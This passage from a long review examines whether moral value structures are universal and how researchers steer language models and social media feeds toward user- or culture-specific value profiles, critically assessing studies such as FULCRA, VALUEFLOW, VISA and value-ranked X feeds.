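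*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* disagrees with Atari and colleagues less than it seems to. It reports that the older five foundations hold up across 30 societies, meaning that the same questions belong to the same foundations in each society. Atari and colleagues found this for their own six foundations too, although the links between the foundations differed across societies.

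### Four meanings of "universal"

Each body of evidence thus supports a different kind of universality:

| What is the same | Evidence | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The order of acts | Trolley problems | How many people accept each act |
| The direction of preferences | Moral Machine | How strong each preference is |
| Approval of certain rules | Ethnographic records | Which rule comes first in a conflict |
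| The links between concerns | Moral foundations, where the links varied | How important each concern is |

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose people in two countries want cars to spare the young and to save more lives. People in the first country give the number of lives a weight of 0.6 and youth a weight of 0.3, and people in the second reverse the weights. If a car must hit either one child or two old people, people in the first country would want it to spare the old people and people in the second would want it to spare the child, although they agree on the direction of both preferences. Similarly, people in both countries could value care more than purity on average, while those who value purity more tend to value care more in one country and less in the other.

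"Universal" can also have a weaker meaning. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), a post on the website Cognition and Culture, discusses a finding that intentions matter much less to moral judgment in some small-scale societies than in others. The post argues that taking intentions into account can be universal and still show up differently across cultures. That may well be true of the human mind, but it is of little use to a designer. If a concern can count as universal even where it makes no difference to a particular judgment, knowing that it is universal doesn't help to predict that judgment.

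The claim that value structure is universal concerns how values are linked to one another. The trolley study and the Moral Machine compare average answers, and the ethnographic studies record approval, so none of them tests this claim. The moral foundations data come closest to testing it, and in those data even the ranking of the links by strength seems to vary, with equality closer to care in Ireland and closer to purity in Peru. A developer who wanted an assistant to weigh moral foundations instead of Schwartz's values could use the same six foundations everywhere, but would have to study each population to learn which of them go together.

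## Language models steered toward a chosen value profile

The engineering claim that changing the weights on values has predictable results is about software, while surveys and dilemmas describe people. A language model has no such weights. Its answers depend on billions of internal numbers, none of which stands for tradition or security, so developers have to change its values indirectly, by giving it instructions, training it further or rewriting its answers. They also need a way to tell which values an answer expresses, and errors in that step carry over into everything else.

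### Answers as points in a value space

Yao and colleagues built the FULCRA dataset for this purpose in 2023. They took 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers, each with two answers from language models. GPT-4 then labeled every answer on 58 narrow items that together make up Schwartz's ten values. It scored an item +1 if the answer aligned with it, −1 if the answer opposed it and 0 if there was no clear connection. GPT-4 did this with five differently worded prompts, and the majority label counted. Where the five labels differed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision. Yao and colleagues then converted the item labels into one number for each of the ten values.

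One of the questions asks how much hitmen cost:

| Answer | Achievement | Conformity | Security | Benevolence | Other six values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that this is illegal and suggests getting help | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists prices | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Aligning a model in this space means moving its answers closer to a target. If the target is the first row, the warning is at distance 0 and the price list is at √(1² + 2² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.2. During training, answers closer to the target would earn a higher reward.

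Yao and colleagues suggest three sources for the target. Experts could choose values that benefit humanity, a survey could supply a country's averages, or users could fill in Schwartz's questionnaire. In the 2023 paper, they don't choose among these or train a model. In a 2024 version, they named the method BaseAlign, enlarged the dataset to about 20,000 answers and reported better alignment than existing methods with less training data.

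With the weights in the family-firm example, an answer that serves benevolence better always gains points unless the weight is zero, but an answer can overshoot a target. If the target has 0 for benevolence, a kind answer is farther away than an indifferent one, even if the user only meant that kindness wasn't a priority. The distance also doesn't reflect how close values are on the value circle. If the target calls for conformity, an answer that serves tradition instead is as far away as one that serves stimulation, although tradition is next to conformity and stimulation is on the other side of the circle.

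The dataset also shows why a normative floor is needed. Safe answers mostly aligned with security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe answers mostly opposed them. Yao and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the ten numbers can be used to detect a harmful answer. But it is a problem for an adjustable profile. A target with +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security is a reasonable description of the many ambitious people who care little about rules or safety, and the list of hitman prices matches it exactly. The connection between these values and safety may be weaker for ordinary questions, which the dataset leaves out.

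To label new answers without GPT-4, Yao and colleagues trained five smaller models as evaluators. The best one, based on Llama 2, gave the right label 83% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 63% for benevolence to 96% for tradition. Some of the high scores don't show that the evaluators can recognize a value. All five scored between 93.5% and 94.4% on hedonism, probably because few answers involve hedonism and a program that always outputs 0 would do about as well. The errors on benevolence matter more, because a model that learns from this evaluator also learns from its mistakes.

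### Setting the intensity of a value

A label of −1, 0 or 1 can't distinguish mild concern for tradition from devotion to it. A longer scale can record that difference, but *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' ratings on such a scale were unstable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value.

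Kim and colleagues therefore have models compare texts instead of rating them. For each value, they collected 10,000 texts and repeatedly asked a model which of two texts supports the value more. They then gave each text a score that makes the results of these comparisons as likely as possible, using this formula:

probability that text A ranks above text B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A text that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. The scores are then rescaled to run from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts with known scores, and repeats this with other texts. The method reduced disagreement about the sign to 29%, which is still high. People agreed with the database about which of two texts expressed a value more strongly in 85% of cases.

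Kim and colleagues fitted each value separately, so a 5 for tradition and a 3 for security don't mean that an answer gives tradition more importance. The scores can only show whether one answer expresses more or less of a value than another answer does, so they can't directly measure the relative importance of values in a profile.

Kim and colleagues steered models by telling them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a particular value, right or duty. They tested 32 of these on ten models with 500 questions. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved far in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved much less, and their benevolence and universalism stayed close to the usual level even when prompted to reject these values strongly. Safety training may explain this. If so, these models already have a sort of normative floor,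 but developers can only find out where it is by testing.

The values also differed in how easily they could be steered. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security was already so high that it could mostly only be lowered. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, which is unfortunate for the two-level design, because it was the one value that Fischer and Schwartz considered a good candidate for measuring differences between cultures. A developer who wanted an assistant to reflect the high priority that Ghanaian teachers give to conformity would have to adjust one of the values that steering changes least.

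A value profile has to set several values at once, so Kim and colleagues also tested combinations. When they prompted for two similar values, the effects roughly added up, and asking for twice as much of one as of the other produced about that ratio. With opposing values, models tended to favor one and neglect the other. When the prompt asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one dropped sharply while the other barely fell or even rose a little.

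When a prompt set targets for five values, the value with the highest target dominated the answer. Values that the model was supposed to reject became weaker but usually didn't turn negative. If universalism had the highest target, conformity could fall even though its target was a slight increase.

This would change the advice in the family-firm case. Two users might both give self-transcendence a weight of 0.4 and self-enhancement 0.2, while the first gives openness 0.3 and conservation 0.1 and the second does the reverse. Under the weighted sum, the first user gets draft A, by 3.2 to 2.6, and the second gets draft B, by 3.4 to 2.4. A model that attends mainly to the highest-weighted value would treat the two users alike, since both put self-transcendence first, and would miss the difference in openness and conservation that determines which draft each user gets.

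Value profiles can still help models predict a group's opinions. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the answers to an opinion survey, then asked models to predict each group's most common answers. Qwen3 was right 59.1% of the time with a profile and 56.6% with only the group's name. Phi-4 improved from 51.2% to 55.7%. Phi-4's predictions improved by 13 percentage points for religious groups but got three points worse for geographic regions. The average gains were small, and they are a much weaker result than being able to set each value at will.

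### Changing the values but not the facts

Steering can also damage the content of an answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, try to prevent this by leaving the original model alone and giving its answers to a second model, which rewrites them. The process has these steps:

1. The original model answers the user's question.
2. A detector estimates how strongly the answer expresses each of Schwartz's ten values.
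3. A translator turns an instruction, such as a request for more conservation, into ten changes.
4. The system adds the changes to the detector's estimates, keeping each result between −1 and 1. This is the target profile.
5. The rewriter produces a new version of the answer that should match the target and keep the facts.

Chen and colleagues trained the rewriter by having it produce several versions of each answer and rewarding those that scored above the group's average. The reward is the sum of a score for matching the target and a score for consistency, which is high if the old and new versions imply each other. The first score is based on *cosine similarity*, which compares the proportions of two profiles but ignores their overall strength. A target of 0.2 for security and 0.1 for tradition therefore produces the same reward as a target of 0.8 and 0.4. The rewriter learns which values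 to emphasize relative to the others, but not how much to emphasize them overall, which VALUEFLOW is designed to control.

| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Similarity to the target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B after VISA training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple instruction | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

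Training mostly made the rewriter better at keeping the original meaning, and barely improved its match with the target profile. Gemini matched the profile better but changed much more of the content. In one example about setting priorities at work, GPT-4o added advice about collective well-being and sustainable practices, while VISA kept the original advice and changed the emphasis.

The comparison lacks a baseline that returns the answer unchanged. Such a baseline would get a perfect score for consistency. It might also match the target fairly well, because most of the requested changes in the training data were at or near zero. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.71 comes from rewriting.

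Rewriting also has a limit, because sometimes a user's values should change the advice itself. Suppose the original model tells the 24-year-old to study abroad, and the user has a conserving profile. The rewriter can add that regular visits home would help keep the family close, but it can't recommend staying without contradicting the original answer, which the consistency score penalizes. VISA is therefore well suited to explaining a medical result to people with different values, since the result should stay the same. When a decision depends on values, however, advice from a rewriter that protects the original answer still reflects the original model's priorities.

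Chen and colleagues also show that a model's values can shift when nobody intends to change them. Training Qwen3-8B on math problems raised its math test score from 52% to 58% but moved its values by 0.077 on their measure. When they used VISA to search for a better set of values for the training texts, the model learned just as much math and its values moved by only 0.044. A developer who sets a model's value profile would therefore need to check the model's values again after every later round of training, whatever the subject.

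### The side effects of moving one value

Chen and Shen measure how shifting one of a model's values affects the other nine. They call the side effects a "value alignment tax". (Chen and colleagues use the same term for the damage that training for knowledge and training for values do to each other.) Chen and Shen had a model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene, the model also wrote two actions for each of the 56 values in Schwartz's first survey, one that expresses the value and one that suppresses it. In a family breakfast scene, for example, the action that expresses pleasure is pouring plenty of syrup on the pancakes.

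The tested models rated these actions on a five-point scale before and after steering, and Chen and Shen converted the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for each of the ten basic values. They steered a model by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt, each showing someone acting on the chosen value or against it.

They describe side effects in two ways, and the difference is important. One is the average change in another value, divided by the average change in the target value. The other is whether the two values change together from scene to scene. These invented numbers show how far the two can diverge after a developer raises security:

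| Change in | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Average | Correlation with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Stimulation | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Hedonism | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Stimulation falls in every scene, on average by 1.5 times as much as security rises, but its changes are uncorrelated with those in security. Hedonism is unchanged on average, though its changes are positively correlated with those in security. A user would notice the loss of stimulation far more, but nVAT, Chen and Shen's main measure, would register only the changes in hedonism.

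The measure summarizes the correlations between the changes in all ten values. It squares every correlation in the table, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by √10. If the table included each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, the result could never be below 1. The published figures are between 0.09 and 0.16, so Chen and Shen must have left those out. That leaves 90 correlations, and if their typical size is r:

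nVAT = √(90r²) / √10 = 3r

An nVAT of 0.12 therefore means a typical correlation of 0.04, so how much one value changes in a scene explains less than 0.2% of the variation in how much another changes.

| Model, with eight examples | Raising security | Lowering power | Lowering hedonism | Lowering stimulation | nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.10–0.11 |
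| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.09–0.12 |

The four middle columns show how far the target value moved, with negative numbers for moves in the wrong direction. These results vary widely. The same kind of prompt moved hedonism by 0.83 in Gemini and by 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, and it made GPT-4o-mini more favorable to stimulation when the aim was to make it less favorable. The nVAT figures are nearly the same everywhere, and the largest differences amount to a typical correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.03. Chen and Shen nevertheless emphasize that interventions with similar gains can have substantially different taxes.

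Even these small correlations may be partly noise. An unsteered model that judges the same actions twice may give slightly different answers, and some of the differences will correlate by chance. Chen and Shen checked that their results hold with a different correlation formula and a different selection of scenes, but they don't compare them with an unsteered model. The weak correlations still give the engineering claim some support, because they suggest that steering toward one value doesn't shift the others in a fixed pattern. But nVAT doesn't measure whether the other values rise or fall on average, which is what a developer would want to know first.

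The results for hedonism also conflict. Kim and colleagues found it hard to lower, but three of Chen and Shen's four models lowered it easily. This is probably because Kim and colleagues scored what models wrote in answer to open questions, while Chen and Shen had them judge ready-made actions. A model may readily disapprove of an indulgence like the extra syrup and still not write like someone who rejects pleasure. A developer who tested a value setting only on judgments could therefore overestimate its effect on conversations.

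Training changed the values less reliably than prompts did. Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) or to prefer the better answer in a pair (*direct preference optimization*). Fine-tuning lowered stimulation by 0.25 on average and preference optimization lowered it by 0.08, with the same nVAT. For power, preference optimization achieved 0.09 and fine-tuning achieved nothing. Both methods failed for security, which was supposed to rise but fell by 0.12 with fine-tuning and 0.15 with preference optimization. The model was small and the training short, so a large company might do better, but a developer can't assume that training for a value will increase it.

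### Do the side effects follow the circle?

Chen and Shen say that their measure recovers the value circle because the values with the strongest links to the others (conformity, tradition and security) are next to each other on it. This is weak evidence, since three values picked at random from a ring of ten would be neighbors about one time in 12. More importantly, the circle predicts which values rise together and which move in opposite directions. It doesn't predict that these three conservation values should have stronger links than the rest, so finding such links doesn't confirm it.

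A better test would look at each pair of values. If the circle holds, raising security should raise conformity and lower stimulation. Chen and Shen report that the strongest links often connect distant values, which fits the circle only if those links are negative, because distant values are supposed to conflict. They found both positive and negative links but give no overall count of how many have the sign that the circle predicts.

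One of Chen and Shen's examples contradicts what the circle predicts. At a health fair in a crowded community center, the unsteered model helps families find the right services and offers to watch their children. After being steered to reduce power, it waits quietly and lets the families manage on their own. Power is opposite universalism and benevolence on the circle, so reducing it should have made the model more helpful, if anything. The model seems to have treated taking charge of anything as a form of power. A developer relying on the circle would not look for this side effect. Chen and Shen chose their examples because the change was large, so this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

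### Whether models organize values as people do

The value circle comes from correlations across many people. A single model has no population to compare, so researchers have to create the variation themselves, and how they do it affects what they find.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) studied the correlations among the values that models express. With ordinary prompts, these correlations did not resemble those found in people. They came much closer when each prompt asked the model to answer as a person who identifies with a particular value, a method called value anchoring. This suggests that models have learned from human writing what someone who loves tradition, for example, is usually like and can play that person, but that their answers don't follow the human pattern by default.

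Kim and colleagues based their steering prompts on the same method, which may explain why conformity fell when universalism had the highest setting. A model playing a person who cares deeply about all of humanity may add other traits it associates with such people, including some independence from social rules. It would then be reproducing the human value structure, which would frustrate a user who asked for both universalism and conformity. Many of the Turkish students in the study by Tevrüz and colleagues cared about both openness and conservation, and a model that faithfully reproduces the average human pattern would have trouble serving them. A humanlike value structure can therefore be a disadvantage in a design that lets people set their own weights.

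In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly. They wrote 140 statements about moral values, using Schwartz's 19 values to cover the whole circle. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns by priority, with room for only eight in the highest column, eight in the lowest and 28 in the middle. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families each ranked the same statements 20 times.

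Three typical viewpoints accounted for the main differences among the people. Zheng and colleagues call them Empathic Protection (the closest match for 22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). They used the statements' positions in these three viewpoints as a map, and compared it with a similar map for each model by rotating one to fit the other.

The model families differed significantly in how well they matched the human map. A good overall match could hide a poor one in some region of values, and rewording the prompt changed the results noticeably. The regional mismatches matter most to a developer, because the side effects of steering also occur in particular regions. If a model's map was distorted around security, a good overall score would give false confidence to a developer about to adjust that value.

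People and models do the same sorting task, but their maps aren't fully comparable. The human map comes from disagreements between people with different convictions, while each model's map comes from largely random differences between its own repeated attempts. A model with firm priorities would produce nearly the same ranking each time, leaving little to build a map from, and Zheng and colleagues treat the map as undefined in the extreme cases. So a poor match may mean that a model relates values differently from people, or only that its random variation doesn't resemble human disagreement. The human map is also specific to 35 people and these 140 statements, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't substitute for the circle that Schwartz found in dozens of countries.

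If models don't organize values as people do, a developer could replace the human categories with ones that fit models better. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a system of five factors from text that models had produced: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that it describes models' values better than Schwartz's system, predicts more accurately how safe a model is, and works better as a target for alignment.

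Categories drawn from models' own text predictably describe models better than categories made for people. The better results in alignment are more interesting, because they suggest that a developer can move a model more easily along these five factors. But users think in terms of human values. Someone who wants an assistant to respect family customs would look for tradition and find only rule-following, which is closer to conformity, and social responsibility, which is much broader. A developer could let users choose weights for human values and then translate those weights into the five factors, but the translation would lose distinctions that some users care about.

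### What a mismatch would do to the design

A developer who trusts the circle might train a model to value security more and then test only stimulation and self-direction. If the model's values are related in some other way, the developer can find no problem in these tests even though benevolence has dropped. The developer would then release a model that is more careful but less kind, with reason to believe that its benevolence had not changed.

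Because there are only ten values, the developer can measure all of them before and after each change, as Chen and Shen do, and doesn't need the circle to decide where to look. This removes much of the reason to build the circle into the shared level as a way to predict side effects. The list is still useful, since a developer can't measure a value that isn't on it. The health-fair example also shows that ten averages aren't enough and that someone has to read the answers.

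Another option is to leave the model unchanged and use the weights to choose among its drafts, as in the family-firm example. Researchers have done something similar with posts in social media feeds. Changing one weight then has no side effects inside the model, and anyone can recalculate the totals. The model must still produce drafts that differ in their values, since no weighting can select advice to stay if no draft contains it. The method also requires a program that scores the drafts correctly, and the best FULCRA evaluator was wrong about benevolence more than a third of the time.

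## Social media feeds ranked by each user's value weights

Weights are easier to apply to a social media feed than to a chatbot, because hundreds of posts expressing different values already exist and the system only has to rank them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a system for X (formerly Twitter) and tested it on people's own feeds. It has both levels of the design, with the same 19 values from Schwartz's refined theory for everyone and weights set by each user.

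### Scoring and sorting posts

GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and link previews, and rates from 0 to 6 how strongly the post expresses each of the 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. The score of a post is the weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Each w is the user's weight for a value, and each v is the post's rating on that value. The system sorts posts from highest to lowest score and keeps ties in X's original order.

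Suppose the 24-year-old from the family firm and one of the parents both see two posts in their feeds, one about a woman who took over her grandparents' bakery and one about a man who quit his job to cycle across Asia. The numbers are invented, and all other ratings and weights are 0.

| | Tradition | Caring | Achievement | Stimulation | Independent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery post | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
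| Cycling post | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Parent's weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 24-year-old's weights | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

For the parent, the bakery post gets 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7 and the cycling post gets 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. For the 24-year-old, the bakery post gets 1.75 and the cycling post gets 10.25, so the two users see the posts in opposite orders.

On the rating scale, a 0 can mean that a post is unrelated to a value or opposes it. A post making fun of people who work for their parents would get 0 for tradition, the same as a post about the weather, so the parent's weight on tradition can't lower its rank. The FULCRA labels avoid this by using −1 for opposition. But the lack of negative ratings also prevents some harm. If a user sets tolerance to −1, they will see fewer tolerant posts, though this weight doesn't raise intolerant posts above neutral ones.

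### Can people recognize their own values in a feed?

For the first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 141 X users in the United States. Participants filled in the questionnaire with 57 portraits, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" pages. The researchers then ranked each person's posts by one of that person's most important values, giving it a weight of 1 and all other values 0. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's own order, without labels, and chose the feed that contained more of the named value. They did this four times, with a different value and new posts each time.

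They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials. Someone who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time, so this result is what we would expect if people could really tell in about 52% of trials and guessed in the rest. Success also depended heavily on the value:

| Value | Correct choices | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | 94% | 16 |
| Caring | 90% | 39 |
| Concern for equality and justice | 89% | 55 |
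| Independence of thought | 73% | 84 |
| Stimulation | 67% | 18 |
| Independence of action | 62% | 71 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 47% | 17 |

Some of these values are harder to explain than others. Stimulation has another disadvantage: it is already common in X's own feed, so a feed sorted by it can look less different from the original. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in people's feeds, counting posts near the top more heavily. Hedonism came first (8.9) and stimulation second (7.1), while values focused on other people and society averaged only 1.6.

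Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take these figures as support for the view that ranking for engagement (clicks, likes and replies) favors individualistic values. The feeds do contain more posts expressing these values, but the ranking may not be the reason. The researchers collected only posts that X's algorithm had selected, so they couldn't compare them with the posts it left out. Perhaps people on X mostly write about fun and novelty.

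In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Depending on their group, they could move one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders, and they watched their feed change as they moved them. They then had to tell the feed that used their settings from the feed in X's order, again in four trials. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and people who had moved more were right 61.5% of the time. After the same correction for guessing, the two groups recognized their feed in about 45% and 23% of trials. Among people who had moved more than one slider, the number of sliders made little difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared one slider with several only after they had noticed the drop, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a planned test.

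Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think the drop probably occurs because people have to keep more values in mind. A smaller follow-up with 69 people gives some reason to doubt this. It compared the re-ranked feed with a random reshuffling of the posts instead of X's order. People with one slider were right 71.1% of the time, and people with all 19 were right 69.4% of the time. Recognition barely fell, even though keeping 19 values in mind is just as hard in this version. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's order may already reflect users' values to a small extent, which would make it harder to tell apart from a feed based on many of those values at once. But the groups had only 32 and 37 people, so chance could also explain the difference between the two versions.

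The experiments support the engineering claim better than most attempts to steer language models do, because users can often see the effect of changing one weight. The effect is much harder to see when a user sets several weights, which is how a value profile is meant to be used.

### What people do with 19 sliders

In the second experiment, 47 people had access to all the sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared each person's slider settings with their answers to the values questionnaire. The correlation was positive for 94% of them and averaged 0.39. So people tend to raise the values they hold, but a correlation of that size leaves about 85% of the variation in the settings unexplained, and a system that set the sliders from a questionnaire would often get them wrong.

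Thirteen other people thought aloud while using the sliders and gave some of the reasons. One wanted more posts about AI and raised achievement to get them. Another cared about nature but lowered that slider because arguments about it on X tend to turn nasty. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, but these weights applied to one website, and sometimes to one topic on it. A developer therefore shouldn't copy a user's feed weights into an assistant that gives career advice. Someone who lowers nature on X may still want an assistant to consider it when recommending a car.

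Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also claim that users' weights mirror the value circle. For each pair of values, they define a distance from θ, the angle between the two values on the circle, and θmax, the largest possible angle:

distance = 1 − 2θ / θmax

The researchers report an average correlation of −0.15 between this measure and the way users weighted the pairs. But the formula gives nearly 1 for neighboring values and −1 for opposite ones, so it measures closeness. Suppose a user sets caring and tolerance, which are close on the circle, to 1, and dominance, which is far from caring, to −1. For this user, closeness correlates positively with similarity of weights. If the researchers correlated closeness with the similarity of the weights, −0.15 is slight evidence against their claim. It supports the claim if they used the gap between the weights instead, or if the printed formula has its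 sign reversed.

A correlation of 0.15, whether positive or negative, explains about 2% of the variation, so the slider settings are very weak evidence about whether people weight values in the pattern of the circle.

The ranking doesn't depend on that pattern anyway. It uses only the list of values, as the weighted sum in the family-firm example does. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory partly because it describes conflicts between values, but they acknowledge that their separate sliders "masked" some of those conflicts. Their weighted sum also can't represent a preference for a combination of values, such as wanting posts about security only if they are also caring. They suggest letting users join values with "and" and "or", or describe what they want in ordinary language.

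Ignoring the conflicts between values may not matter much in a feed. The circle describes single acts that serve one value at the expense of another, but a feed contains many posts, which can serve different values. The 24-year-old can raise the weights on both tradition and stimulation and read about a bakery and then a bicycle trip, but has to choose between staying at the firm and leaving it. Success with feeds is therefore only limited evidence that the approach would work in a system that has to recommend one course of action.

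### Seventy-eight values without a circle

If the structure supplies only a list, a different list might work as well. The browser extension in *Alexandria* offers 78 values. Its developers started with 145 from six sources: Rokeach's survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs, psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and three lists made for recommendation systems and social media. They cut the list to 111 by removing values that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts (a correlation of at least 0.6).

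This merging removes duplicates, but two values may appear together in posts even though different people hold them. Posts about family customs, for example, might often mention both obedience and independence. One use of the circle is to guess missing weights, and the extension has a simple substitute for this. After a user rates five starting values, the extension compares the wording of their names and definitions with that of the other values and suggests the ten closest matches. The user then chooses whether to raise, lower or ignore each one, so a poor guess does little harm.

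In an experiment with 257 people, 44 got all 78 values and the rest each got the values from only one of the six sources. People with the full list set about half of the values. Apart from the starting values, they most often chose wisdom, usefulness and helpfulness, and many lowered "Spam, Reposts, Bots". Usefulness and spam are not values in Schwartz's sense of guiding principles in life. These choices suggest that even a complete list of basic values leaves out much of what people want from a feed.

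The full list also seemed to change how people used broad values. Equality had an average weight of 0.50 among people who saw only the shorter list containing it, and 0.07 among people who saw the full list. The developers think people with more choice replaced equality with more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion. That is plausible, but the two averages come from different people, and nobody asked them to explain their choices.

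Ten of the 12 people the developers interviewed preferred the full list to the shorter one they had tried. But they all used the shorter list first, so some may have preferred the full list because they had already learned how the extension worked. None of the six shorter lists was Schwartz's, and neither team compared the two systems directly. We therefore don't know whether users would prefer Schwartz's full circle of 19 values or the extension's 78, which don't form a circle. Some users of the extension said it lacked certain values, including wealth and "cultural values". Schwartz's list does include wealth, so a theory can help developers notice what a large collection has missed.

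### Disagreement about what a post expresses

Both systems need correct labels, but people often disagree about which are correct. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts after some training and a short test. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition. They disagreed a good deal about humility, because only some took the post as a reminder not to judge people too quickly.

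Epstein and colleagues measured agreement between two people by ranking the 19 values according to each person's ratings of a post, then correlating the two rankings. The average correlation was only 0.20. This measure understates agreement because most ratings are 0. If two people each find a single, different value in a post, their correlation is −0.06 even though they agree on the other 17. If neither finds any values, they agree perfectly, but the post isn't counted. The result still shows that two people often disagree about which values stand out in a post.

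Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. This is a problem for a system that stores only weights, because an ambitious user may put a high weight on achievement and also see it in posts where the model detects none. The Brazilian and British students disagreed in a similar way when they connected the same acts with different values.

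GPT-4o without further training agreed with people slightly less (0.17) than they agreed with each other. This can be true even though GPT-4o was closer to the average human rating than a typical person was (an error of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07) in the test that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to justify their labels. Suppose four people rate a post 0, 0, 6 and 6 for humility. A model that gives it a 3 matches their average exactly, while each person is 4 points away from the average of the other three. But the model's rating is still 3 points away from each person's own. If all four want to see humility, a feed that uses the 3 will rank the post too high for the two who rated it 0 and too low for the two who rated it 6.

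Epstein and colleagues improved the labels in two steps:

| Whose ratings a person's ratings are compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The adjustment uses the person's answers to 25 extra questions, each about one value in one post. The researchers chose questions that people had disagreed about in a pilot study. Epstein and colleagues emphasize this step and argue that posts often have no single correct label, but about three quarters of the total improvement came from the previous step, in which the model learned what people agree on. The adjustment was also easier than it would be in practice, because the model had already learned from other ratings by the same people,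 so it might help new users less.

Even so, if a system needs personal labels as well as personal weights, its shared level contains only the names and definitions of the values. Every rater in this study was American, and people from different countries may well disagree more.

### Who sets the weights

The feed experiments also took place only in the United States, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would recognize their values in a feed or choose different weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues add that GPT-4o's labels may overrepresent values that matter more in Western countries, a bias that would be hard to detect without an agreed set of correct labels. The system responds to differences between individuals, but nobody has yet tested it across cultures.

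The experiments also don't show that a value-ranked feed is good for anyone. Participants used the system once and then had to recognize a feed. A feed full of posts about personal security could be easy to recognize and still make its user anxious. Some of the people interviewed for *Alexandria* said they felt more in control of what they saw, which is a benefit in itself, but we don't know how they would feel after a month.

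Users might also remove every view they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value's weight compared with the rest of the population, so that nobody could completely mute a competing value. Such a limit would restrict personal weights for the sake of public debate, and someone would have to decide how strict to make it. Epstein and colleagues warn that advertisers could use the same measurements to aim messages at people's values.

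Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend user control partly because they worry that platforms or governments could use the method to force values on people. The weighted sum works the same way whoever supplies the weights. A government that wanted citizens to see more respect for authority could raise the weight on conformity in every feed without deleting any posts. People would probably find this hard to notice. In the second experiment, participants were right only 61.5% of the time, even though they had set several weights themselves and had the two feeds side by side.

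## Priorities set for a culture or a country

The people in the feed experiments set their own weights, but most users of an assistant will never fill in a values questionnaire or move 19 sliders, so the system needs starting weights from another source. Researchers can infer them from data about the user's community, though the result may misdescribe that community. A company can also negotiate them with a government, but then they may reflect only what the community's rulers want.

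### A community as a starting guess

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues released Re3Culture, the dataset behind their case for aligning models with cultural communities. Part of that case is practical, since an assistant knows almost nothing about a new user and collecting enough data on each person is expensive. They suggest treating information about the user's community as an "informative, revisable prior", meaning a starting guess that the assistant revises as it learns about the person. They say this guess should never override values the user has expressed or replace attention to the situation.

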